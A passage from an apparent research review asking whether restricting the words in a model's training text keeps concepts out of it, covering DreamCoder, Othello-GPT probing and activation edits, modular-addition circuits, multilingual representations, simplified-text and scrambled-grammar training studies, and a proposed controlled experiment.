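Here q means "ancestor", and the two rules cover any number of generations. Without a rule that refers to itself, any finite list of rules stops at some generation. Deleting the word "ancestor" would therefore do little to keep the program from defining the concept, and forbidding self-referring rules would do much more.

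The best-known system that builds up its own language is described by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*. DreamCoder receives tasks, each with a few examples of inputs and correct outputs, and writes a short program to solve each one. It ranks candidate programs by this score:

P(task | program) × P(program | language)

For most of the tasks, P(task | program) is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 otherwise. P(program | language) is higher for programs that are shorter in the current language. After a round of tasks, DreamCoder looks for pieces that its solutions share. It adds a piece to the language as a new function if this shortens the solutions by more than the length of the function's definition. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need, and then starts another round.

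In one example, DreamCoder had written a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. The two programs looked different, but DreamCoder could rewrite them in about 10¹⁴ equivalent ways, some of which shared a piece that applies an operation to each item. DreamCoder added this function, which programmers call *map*, to its language.

New functions can build on earlier ones. When working with lists, DreamCoder first learned a function that picks out the items that meet a condition. It used that function to build one that finds the largest number, and used that one to build another that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on. The sorting program has five function calls in the extended language and 32 in the original. DreamCoder found the five-call version in under ten minutes,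 while Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search in the original language would take more than 10⁷² years.

The original language could therefore express the program, but no practical search would have found it. On a set of text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before it had extended its language and trained its network, and 79.6% afterwards. A missing term can put a solution out of reach in practice, but only as long as the system cannot add the term itself.

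DreamCoder also worked on physics, starting with arithmetic and a few functions for handling lists. It received numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and after eight rounds it had learned 93% of them. It first built operations on vectors, then a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Its starting language had no term for a vector or a force. However, the researchers had sorted the examples by law and chosen which quantities to include, so they had already done much of a physicist's work.

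### Vectors instead of formulas

Every term that DreamCoder invents is a formula made from older terms. The internal state of a neural network is a list of numbers, or vector, and it does not have to correspond to any string in the training language. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its prediction error, which for a language model is usually:

error = −log P(next token | text so far)

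The error is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The formula does not include the vectors between input and output. If tracking a property would improve the predictions, training can produce a pattern for it in those vectors, even if no token or combination of tokens describes it.

The number of layers in a network limits how many steps of calculation it can do before each prediction, and some patterns are easier for it to learn than others. These limits come from the network's design and training, and nobody can infer them from its vocabulary.

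### Othello-GPT

The most closely studied example is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns putting black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves does not state who holds each square. A reader has to work that out, because a disc can change colour many times in a game.

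Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, gave their model, Othello-GPT, a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square except the four centre squares, which are full from the start. The language had no words for "black", "white", "row" or "board", and it could not describe them indirectly, since any string of its words was just a list of moves. But the moves completely determine the state of the board, so the training text still contained that information. This makes it a much purer case of word restriction than any rewritten English text.

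The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Nobody gave it the rules or told it which squares were next to each other. Before training, the next move it ranked highest was illegal 93% of the time, and after training 0.01% of the time. To check that the model had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

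The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each board square from the model's activations. A small neural-network probe misread only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe misread about 26% on an untrained copy of the model, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate. Simpler linear probes had error rates above 20%.

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg discovered this encoding (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). It makes sense for a model that has to predict both players' moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for each player once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

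To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations partway through a calculation until the probe's output showed one disc in a different state. Then they let the model finish and counted how many legal moves on the altered board its predictions missed and how many illegal ones they included.

| Altered board | Errors per position without the edit | Errors per position with the edit |
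|---|---|---|
| 1,000 boards that can occur in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 boards that cannot occur in a real game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The impossible boards are especially good evidence, because the model cannot have met them in training and remembered which moves followed. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a much simpler edit:

new activations = old activations + α · v

Here v is the direction the probe learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the size of the change. So Othello-GPT represents the board and uses this representation to predict moves, but it can't report what is on the board, such as a black disc, because it outputs only the names of squares.

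Later work has repeated the result with other network designs and training methods. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a single model on ordinary Othello and on a version with the names of the squares scrambled. The model learned the same arrangement of the board under both sets of names. The directions that probes found for the two versions initially had a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation of one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment.

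### What the board representation leaves out

Othello-GPT seems to work out much of the board from many local rules. For example, one of its neurons becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. The neuron then pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule applies only at that place on the board, and when it is wrong, later layers have to correct it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that the model has an internal representation of the board but also relies on brittle heuristics.

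The model does not always need the full board to identify legal moves, either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board becomes correct. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough.

A more serious criticism is that the model may not be able to use the board for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on small sets of new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that had learned to organise games by their boards should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 to 1, a transformer (the design that Othello-GPT uses) scored 0.70 on this test after training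 on Othello and 0.71 without that training. The Othello-trained model was also worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the model without that training.

Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced still had the same legal moves as the true one. They concluded that such a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

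This does not contradict the experiments with edited activations, which show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board for the task it trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested what networks do when they have to learn a different task from little data. But their result suggests that the training task helps determine which distinctions a network draws most strongly. No word in the training language named any board, so the vocabulary cannot explain why networks merged some boards and not others. The networks seem to have merged boards with the same legal moves because doing so does not make their predictions of legal moves worse.

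Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planets. They trained a network to predict orbits, which it did almost perfectly, and then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. The network's predictions fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas was Newton's. The training data recorded only positions, so the network may have missed the concept of force because nothing named it.

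The tokens did turn out to be part of the problem, but because there were too many of them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network had to learn from scratch that interval 3,001 lies next to interval 3,002, and it learned this only roughly. In a simpler experiment with a point moving back and forth, Liu and colleagues measured how well the tokens' vectors lined up with true positions, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. For a vocabulary of V tokens and D tokens of training data, they found:

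1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, a network with twice the vocabulary needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. A smaller vocabulary therefore made the concept of position easier to learn, although very few tokens would make the positions too coarse for accurate predictions.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network received. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve. With only the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force. The data contained no words for ellipses or forces. A network can therefore lack a concept for reasons unrelated to words. If a model trained on restricted text lacked a concept of magnetism, an experimenter would need to rule out such reasons before attributing the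 gap to the restriction.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that another small network, trained to do modular addition, used trigonometry to get its answers, a concept its designers had not thought to look for. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after a maximum, like the hours on a clock. The network's vocabulary contained little more than the numbers themselves.

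The network had placed the numbers around circles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives the position of a number a, when there are n numbers in all:

[cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)]

The whole number f, the frequency, sets how many times the sequence goes around the circle. On a clock with twelve hours and f = 1, the number 8 is at 240° and the number 6 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. So 8 + 6 = 2, as it should on a clock. The network adds angles by using identities from school trigonometry:

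cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

On one circle, neighbouring answers lie close together and are easy to confuse. The network therefore does the calculation on several circles with different frequencies and picks the answer on which they agree best, although its training data contained no references to angles or circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these networks use between three and eight frequencies, and that the researchers confirmed their account by removing parts of the network and measuring the effect.

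The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on the rest. Much later, its score on new sums rose sharply, a pattern known as grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the circuit for this general method had been growing gradually while the test scores hardly moved. Anyone who tests a model only by its answers could therefore miss a concept that is already forming.

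Training on the same text can also produce different representations, so the language does not determine which one a network learns. In modular addition, some networks add the two numbers' positions as vectors instead of adding their angles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it learns.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports related machinery in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model rather than a tiny network trained on a single task. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds six to eight to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It represents the numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12, as the months do. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer,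 for months, weekdays and plain sums. English has words for the months, and mathematicians have a name for these circular patterns, but the model did not need training text that explained the method in order to develop it.

### Concepts that people had not named

The Othello board and the angles on a circle were new to the networks, but people already had words for them. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero let researchers look for concepts that people might lack. It became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing human games or any text about chess.

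Schut and colleagues searched its activations for such concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which they posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They treated a concept as a direction v in the activations. To find one, they took positions where AlphaZero had considered two lines of play and preferred one of them. They then looked for a direction, using as few of the network's numbers as possible, that satisfied:

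v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the line AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ for those along the line it rejected. A direction that meets this condition distinguishes good plans from bad ones in those positions.

Many such directions would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same type. They also compared activations from AlphaZero's games with those from strong human players' games, and kept directions that the AlphaZero activations accounted for better.

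Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each chose moves in a set of positions, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred there, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers gave them only examples, without names or definitions. All four did better on the new positions. The study had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to an unusual type of puzzle. A player who found AlphaZero's move also might not have formed the same concept as AlphaZero. The earlier version of the program improved after training on the examples, which is stronger evidence that the concepts are real.

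If a model has a concept that people have no word for, people can also try inventing one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed this in their position paper, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new token to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and trained only that token's vector, leaving the rest of the model frozen. They used about 2,100 training examples, each consisting of a question that ended with a request for an answer of the new type, followed by a suitable answer.

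The researchers did this for seven simple concepts, such as flattering the user or answering in one sentence. For each, they measured the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The new word closed between 95% and 105% of the gap for six of the concepts, and 36% for the seventh, long answers. Since the rest of the model had not changed, the new vector must have relied on abilities already in the model's weights.

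The model could often describe what a new word meant, although its training had included no descriptions. When the researchers asked it for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", which seemed wrong to them. But asking the model for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, the request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Both models had apparently learned to treat "lack" as a request for brevity, a meaning the word does not have for people.

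Most of these concepts have English names, so the experiment is weak evidence that models contain concepts nobody has named. It is better evidence about how easily someone can restore a missing word. If developers removed "magnet" from a model's vocabulary, a person with access to its weights could add a token for it, as long as the model already represented magnets or could represent them using other concepts it had. Hewitt and colleagues let the model read the new words but not write them, so this version of the method affects what people can say to the model more than what it can write.

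### New meanings from a prompt

A familiar word can also take on a new meaning without further training, as Park, Lee and colleagues showed in *In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025). They assigned everyday words, such as "apple" and "bird", to the points of a square grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B long prompts in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The prompts did not mention a grid, and the words' usual meanings did not help predict the next word.

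With a short prompt, the model's activations for the words reflected their usual meanings. As the prompt grew longer, the activations shifted until they matched the layout of the grid, and the model increasingly predicted words that were neighbours on it. The weights did not change. The new arrangement did not always replace the old one. When the researchers put the days of the week around a ring in a shuffled order, the usual order remained the most prominent pattern, and the new order appeared alongside it.

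The prompt specified which words were neighbours, and the model had the ability to turn this into a map. Restricting the training language does little to prevent this, because if a model has learned to represent spatial layouts, a user can give it a new one using whatever words are available.

Models can also learn from a description instead of examples. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to five models, including older ones such as GPT-4o. They gave no sample sentences and chose rules that conflicted with common patterns in ordinary text. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models' usual word patterns therefore did not fully determine what they could write. The study looked only at the models' output, so it does not show whether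 they underwent an internal rearrangement like the one with the grid.

### How much a probe can prove

Much of this evidence depends on probes, which can score highly by detecting information in the activations that the model never uses. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes may therefore make a model's picture of its world look sounder than it is. The edits to Othello-GPT's activations are stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy because they test whether the model uses the information.

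The input itself can also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a "floor", the score that someone could get from simple features of the input without looking inside the model. The "ceiling" is the best score that the full input allows. The useful measure is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

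For Othello, Garg calculated the floor from a record of which player had placed each disc, ignoring every later change of colour. This record gives the right answer for 80% of squares. The linear probes for black and white reached only 74%, so they gave no evidence that the model had worked out which discs change colour. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, closing more than nine-tenths of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. A nonlinear probe for black and white closed 45% of the gap. The results therefore still support the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, although a linear probe can show this only when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

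Other well-known results are weaker evidence. One set of probes seemed to read a user's age, gender, education and wealth from a model's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but Garg found that a simple classifier could reach 92–98% using just the words of the conversation. The conversations were role-plays in which the "users" deliberately revealed these facts, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represented them. By contrast, probes for whether a statement is true reached 97% when the researchers trained them on comparisons of numbers and tested them on translations from Spanish, where the floor was 49%, no better than guessing.

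A test for magnetism in a model trained on restricted text would face the same problem. If every scene with a hidden magnet also mentions a dark stone, a probe could score well by detecting the words "dark" and "stone". The experimenter would have to include scenes in which an ordinary dark stone does nothing and check whether the probe can distinguish them from the scenes with a magnet.

All the concepts in these experiments also helped the system with nearly every example it saw, an advantage that many real subjects lack. Every move in Othello depends on the board, and every sum in modular addition depends on the numbers' positions on the circle. Forming a concept helps a network much less when the subject is rare in a large corpus. If iron filings appear in only three passages out of a billion, representing magnetism will help a network predict those three a little better, but memorising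 them can help just as much.

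## What changes in a model when the wording changes and the content stays

Othello-GPT formed its concepts from an unusually small and regular language. To find out whether wording affects what a model learns from ordinary prose, researchers need to train models on texts that contain the same information in different words. This is hard because most changes of wording also add or remove information. Researchers have come closest by training models on a second language, rewriting a corpus in simpler English, and scrambling the grammar of sentences.

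### A second language

The most carefully controlled of these studies is *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026). It compares 40 language models of 310 million weights each, with the same design, tokenizer and training recipe. Some were trained only on English, while the rest alternated between English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and Persian. The researchers asked whether the second language changed how a model represents English concepts. For example, a model also trained on Chinese might place "wedding dress" closer to red and further from white.

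Nobody can compare two models' activations directly, because each model arranges them in its own arbitrary coordinates. The researchers therefore rotated one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other concepts on 50 contrasts, such as white and red, or sacred and secular. For each contrast, they measured how far models a and b disagreed:

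D = average over all concepts w of | xᵃ(w) · uᵃ − xᵇ(w) · uᵇ |

Here x(w) is a model's activations for the concept w, and u is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other. Two English-only models also differ if they start from different random seeds, which set chance details of training such as the starting weights. The researchers subtracted this difference to measure how much the second language added.

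| What the two models had in common | English documents | Ordinary disagreement | Added by the second language | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | same | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | different | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | same | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | different | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The second language had an effect in all four comparisons, though a much smaller one than chance. The effect appeared within the first 500 of 3,000 training steps and was largest, on average, in the middle layers. A set of 100 common physical terms, including parts of the body, moved at least as much as cultural concepts such as weddings.

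The concepts moved, but the measure could not have detected whether a model lost one, because it gives every word a position on every contrast, even a word that the model barely understands. Mukherjee and colleagues also did not test whether the shifts changed what the models wrote, and they trained only one model for each pair of languages.

The experiment also did not isolate wording. The texts in the second language were not translations of the English ones, so a model trained on Chinese was also trained on different content. The bilingual model also either trained for twice as long as the English-only model or saw half as much English, and no comparison could remove both differences. A better test of wording would train one model on English and French texts, and the other on the same English texts plus English translations of the French ones.

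### Shared concepts and the pull of English

Another way to vary the wording is to give one model the same content in several languages and check whether it represents that content once or many times. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) did this for grammatical concepts such as plural, past tense and gender. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

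They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a list of directions called features:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

In this formula, x is the model's activations, b is a constant, each v is a feature and each f is that feature's strength. Training keeps most strengths at zero for any given text, which tends to produce features that people can interpret. One feature might respond to plural nouns, for example.

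The researchers then trained a separate probe for each grammatical concept in each language and estimated which 32 features most influenced each probe. For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as far, to 64%. The researchers could also change the grammar of a model's translations by changing shared features while it was translating.

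*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found that this sharing is uneven. The paper used the logit lens, which applies the last step of a model's prediction to the activations of an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, its middle layers gave "water", "lake" and "sun" before the later layers gave the French words. Small grammatical words such as *du* mostly appeared without an English equivalent first. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words Gemma-2-27b wrote but 41% of those Aya-23-35B wrote, which was trained on many more languages.

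The logit lens can return only tokens in the model's vocabulary. If an activation represents water independently of any language, the lens still returns a word for it, and in a model trained mostly on English that word will often be English. A concept with no word for it would show up as a related word or as noise. English words in the lens's output are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that a model thinks in English.

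A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the models' output. Schut and colleagues subtracted the activations for one text from those for another, such as "hate" from "love", and added the difference to a model's activations while it was writing. This pushed the model towards the topic of love. Differences computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language.

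These findings fit together if a model's activations combine a shared meaning with a marker for the language. Schut and colleagues tested this with questions about capital cities:

h("capital of Canada") = Ottawa + English
h("hoofdstad van Canada") = Ottawa + Dutch

If this is right, the average of the two activations should still contain all of "Ottawa" and half of each language. When the researchers averaged activations like this, the models answered about as accurately as before. Only the language of the answer changed, and it tended towards English. Several languages can therefore share a meaning that still lies closest to the words of the language that supplied most of the training text.

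All these models were trained on English, so they are poor evidence about a model trained only on a restricted language. They are better evidence about a shortcut developers might take, which is to teach a restricted language to a model already trained on English. That model will probably attach the new words to its existing concepts, as Qwen seems to have done with Toki Pona.

### Habits of word order

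A language can affect a model's performance even when the model has the relevant concept. For *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 short chains of cause and effect in matching English and Chinese versions. In one, a toaster heats, so bread toasts, so its aroma spreads. The model has to give the final result. In the reversed version, the sentence starts with the aroma and ends with the toaster. Putting an effect before its cause is common in English but rare in Chinese.

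| Model | English, usual order | English, reversed | Chinese, usual order | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% |

The smallest Qwen model did much worse on reversed Chinese. Its attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token, went disproportionately to the first phrase, where Chinese sentences usually put the cause. Wang and colleagues conclude that models absorb the reasoning habits of each language. But the Qwen models with 7 billion weights or more did slightly better on reversed Chinese than on the usual order, so any such habits no longer led them to the wrong answer.

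Even the smallest model had the concept of a cause, since it answered over 90% of the Chinese questions correctly when they were in the usual order. The prompt contained all the information it needed, but it had trouble reading an unfamiliar arrangement. When it answered correctly in both languages, its activations at the end of the chain became very similar in the last layers. The researchers made this comparison only for correct answers, so it does not show where the model's processing failed when it answered incorrectly.

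### Training on simpler text

Experiments on simplified text are closer to the proposal for a restricted training language, because the models start with no other language. The best-known early example is TinyStories, a dataset that Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li published in 2023. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes it as 2 million synthetic stories in words that three- and four-year-olds understand. Very small models trained on these stories could write fluent, coherent stories.

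TinyStories showed how little vocabulary a model needs to learn to write. It cannot isolate the effect of leaving out words, because stories for small children also leave out most of what adults write about. If a model trained on TinyStories can't explain interest rates, the cause may be that no story described a loan. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that a newer dataset has more varied grammar, but that dataset also consists of simple fiction.

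Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to keep the content the same. They took 2 billion tokens of educational web pages and had a language model rewrite each paragraph in shorter sentences and more common words. If a rewrite failed basic checks, they dropped the paragraph from both versions. The number of different words fell from 5.23 million to 2.76 million, still far more than an 850-word list. They then trained models of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million weights, on each version. The table gives the scores of the two largest models on each version, in per cent or on a similar scale.

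| Test | 256M, original text | 256M, simplified | 500M, original text | 500M, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven language tasks, after fine-tuning | 69.8 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 70.8 |
| Grammar (BLiMP supplement) | 62.6 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 63.8 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 56.2 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| Keeping track of things in a text | 29.7 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 22.1 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 42.1 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 34.0 |

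Simpler wording made almost no difference once the researchers had fine-tuned the models for a task, and it helped slightly with grammar. It hurt most clearly on science questions, where the models trained on the original text scored higher at five of the six model sizes. Scores for keeping track of things rise and fall as model size increases, and guessing would score 20%. Every model started from the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary by chance.

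Velasco and Roque attribute the losses to reduced variety in the wording, but the simplification also removed some content. In one of their examples, the writer was sitting in an office and a man had made inappropriate comments. The simplified version omits the office and changes the man to "someone". By their automatic measure, 21% of the simplified paragraphs were less than 80% similar in meaning to the originals.

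The length of the corpus also suggests that the simplified text lost some information. Based on word frequencies alone, an average word carried 10.58 bits in the original and 9.87 in the simplified text. At that rate, the simplified text would need about 7% more words than the original to carry as much information (10.58 / 9.87 ≈ 1.07). It had 8% fewer, though some of the words cut were probably padding.

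The science questions kept their original wording, so a model that had learned the relevant fact in simple words could still fail because the question used a term it had not learned. The lower scores might therefore come from missing facts, unfamiliar terms in the questions, or concepts that were harder to learn from simple text, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

A companion study, *Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025), compared models trained on the original corpus twice with models trained on it once along with the simplified version. For the models with 256 million weights, mixing in the simplified text raised the average score on fine-tuned tasks from 73.9 to 75.7, and the score for keeping track of things from 30.1 to 35.0. Simple wording does not seem harmful in itself, and it can help a model learn when the original text supplies the details.

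Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025) restricted the vocabulary much more in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, instructing GPT-4 to rewrite a mixed corpus using only the 2,000 most common words. One passage explained histiocytosis, in which a person has too many histiocytes, a specialised kind of immune cell. In the new version, a person with "HI Illness" has too many "HI cells", which are "special cells in our body". The invented label keeps the link between the illness and the cells, but the rewrite omits that they are immune cells.

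As instructed, GPT-4 also removed information. It replaced people's names with names from a short list, made most dates vague, and left out advertisements and web links. A passage about the musician Barry Gibb became one about a Mr Benjamin who sings old songs. The corpus shrank from 100 million tokens to 71 million.

Models of four designs, each with about 14 million weights, did better on average after training on the simplified corpus. However, Yang and colleagues had rewritten the tests in the same simple style, which favoured the models trained on it. The result suggests that tiny models learn basic language skills more efficiently from clean, simple text. Nobody tested whether the models knew less about illness or music, though the simplified corpus surely contained less for them to learn from.

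### Scrambled grammar

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme version of this experiment, in which the words stay the same but the grammar becomes unlike that of any human language. The linguists altered an English corpus in several ways and trained copies of GPT-2 small on each version to test a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones.

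They measured learning mainly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ P(next token))

One version shuffled the tokens of each sentence into a new random order. This destroys information, because nobody can recover the original sentence, and adds noise that no model could predict. Ten different tokens have about 3.6 million possible orders, so specifying one takes 21.8 bits. This version had the highest perplexity.

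Other versions used a fixed rule, such as one particular rearrangement for all sentences of ten tokens. This is reversible and removes no information, so a perfect learner would eventually predict the text as well as English. But the changes made the text harder for GPT-2 to learn. Its perplexity was higher for every altered language than for the matching version closest to English. The gap was large when the rule rearranged the whole sentence, and much smaller when it reversed the word order or rearranged tokens only within groups of three.

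In the mildest change, the researchers turned the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural into a separate marker and placed it four tokens or four words after the verb. Human languages do not seem to have grammatical rules that require counting words. GPT-2 still learned to predict the marker in the right place, though less confidently than when it came directly after the verb.

Kallini and colleagues then took activations from a sentence with a plural subject and inserted them into the same sentence with a singular subject. If the model switched to the plural marker, those activations carried the information about number. All the models had developed the same mechanism. It worked almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps in the model trained on the version closest to English, and took longer in the models trained with counting rules. The unnatural grammar delayed the models'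 use of singular and plural but did not prevent it.

Later studies have questioned whether models distinguish possible from impossible languages in general. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) used translations of the same sentences in 12 languages, so each model received the same content. In 11 of the languages, the original was easier to learn than every scrambled version. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English scrambled in groups of three. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that learning even some impossible languages shows that models do not learn as people do.

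That dispute is about whether models resemble people, and its outcome doesn't change the delays. A developer could use unnatural grammar to slow a model's learning, but the model would learn every subject more slowly, including the ones the developer wants it to learn. The evidence for the delays also comes from one small model design, and more training data or a larger model might shorten them.

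### Delayed concepts and absent ones

A concept that has moved, one that a model learns late and one that it never learns can all produce a difference between two models. To tell a delay from an absence, an experimenter has to follow both models throughout training. Let T be the number of times a model has to read the facts about a subject before it reaches a chosen score on tests of the concept:

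delay = T(restricted wording) / T(full wording)

A delay of 1 means that the wording made no difference, and a delay of 3 means that the restricted model needed three times as many readings. If the concept is absent, the restricted model never reaches the score, even with more training or a larger model. A concept that has only moved can have a delay of 1, since a model may arrange its activations differently and still give the right answers. None of the experiments above found a concept absent while the text still contained the information about it, but they were not good tests of this because they either measured no particular concept or allowed the content to change.

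The experiment that would settle the matter needs the same facts in a full and in a restricted vocabulary. The experimenter could begin with a database instead of existing prose. It might list thousands of imaginary objects, what each is made of, and what happens when two of them come close together. A program or a language model would then write up every entry in several ways:

- in ordinary English, including "magnet" and related words
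- in the same English with an invented word in place of "magnet"
- with descriptions instead of "magnet" and all its synonyms
- entirely in a small vocabulary, such as the 850 words of Basic English

The invented word should make almost no difference, because only the label has changed. If it made a noticeable difference, something would be wrong with the experiment. The version with descriptions shows the effect of losing one word, and the version in Basic English shows the effect of a restricted language as a whole.

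Before training a model, the experimenter would have to check that the rewriting had preserved the content. Independent readers could try to reconstruct the database from each version. If they recovered 99% of the entries from ordinary English but only 90% from Basic English, the rewriting would have removed information, and the writers would have to restore detail until the two figures matched. Velasco and Roque measured overall similarity in meaning, which can stay high even when a sentence loses a crucial fact.

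The restricted versions would be longer, so the experimenter could give every model the same number of facts or the same number of tokens, but not both. The experimenter could run the comparison both ways, as Mukherjee and colleagues did with English and total training. Each version would also need several models with different random seeds, because the differences between seeds can be larger than the effect of the wording. The test questions should use only words that every model has read.

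Finally, the experimenter would repeat the experiment at several model sizes, perhaps from 100 million to 10 billion weights. If the delay shrank as the models grew, as the trouble with reversed Chinese did among the Qwen models, the restriction would offer little protection against the most capable systems. If the restricted models did no better than chance at every size, that would be the first good evidence that missing words can keep a concept out of a model. The experimenter would also need a corpus with the facts about magnets removed, to check that the tests can detect when a concept is absent.

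## What changes in a model when a subject is removed from its training text

Researchers have removed whole subjects from training corpora, including medicine, viruses and programming languages. In this method, known as data filtering, they train one model on the full text and another on what is left. The filtered models lack abilities that ordinary models of the same size have. No experiment that changed only the wording of the training text has clearly shown such a loss. However, removing a subject usually removes its vocabulary too, so it takes care to tell which of the two removals caused the loss of abilities.

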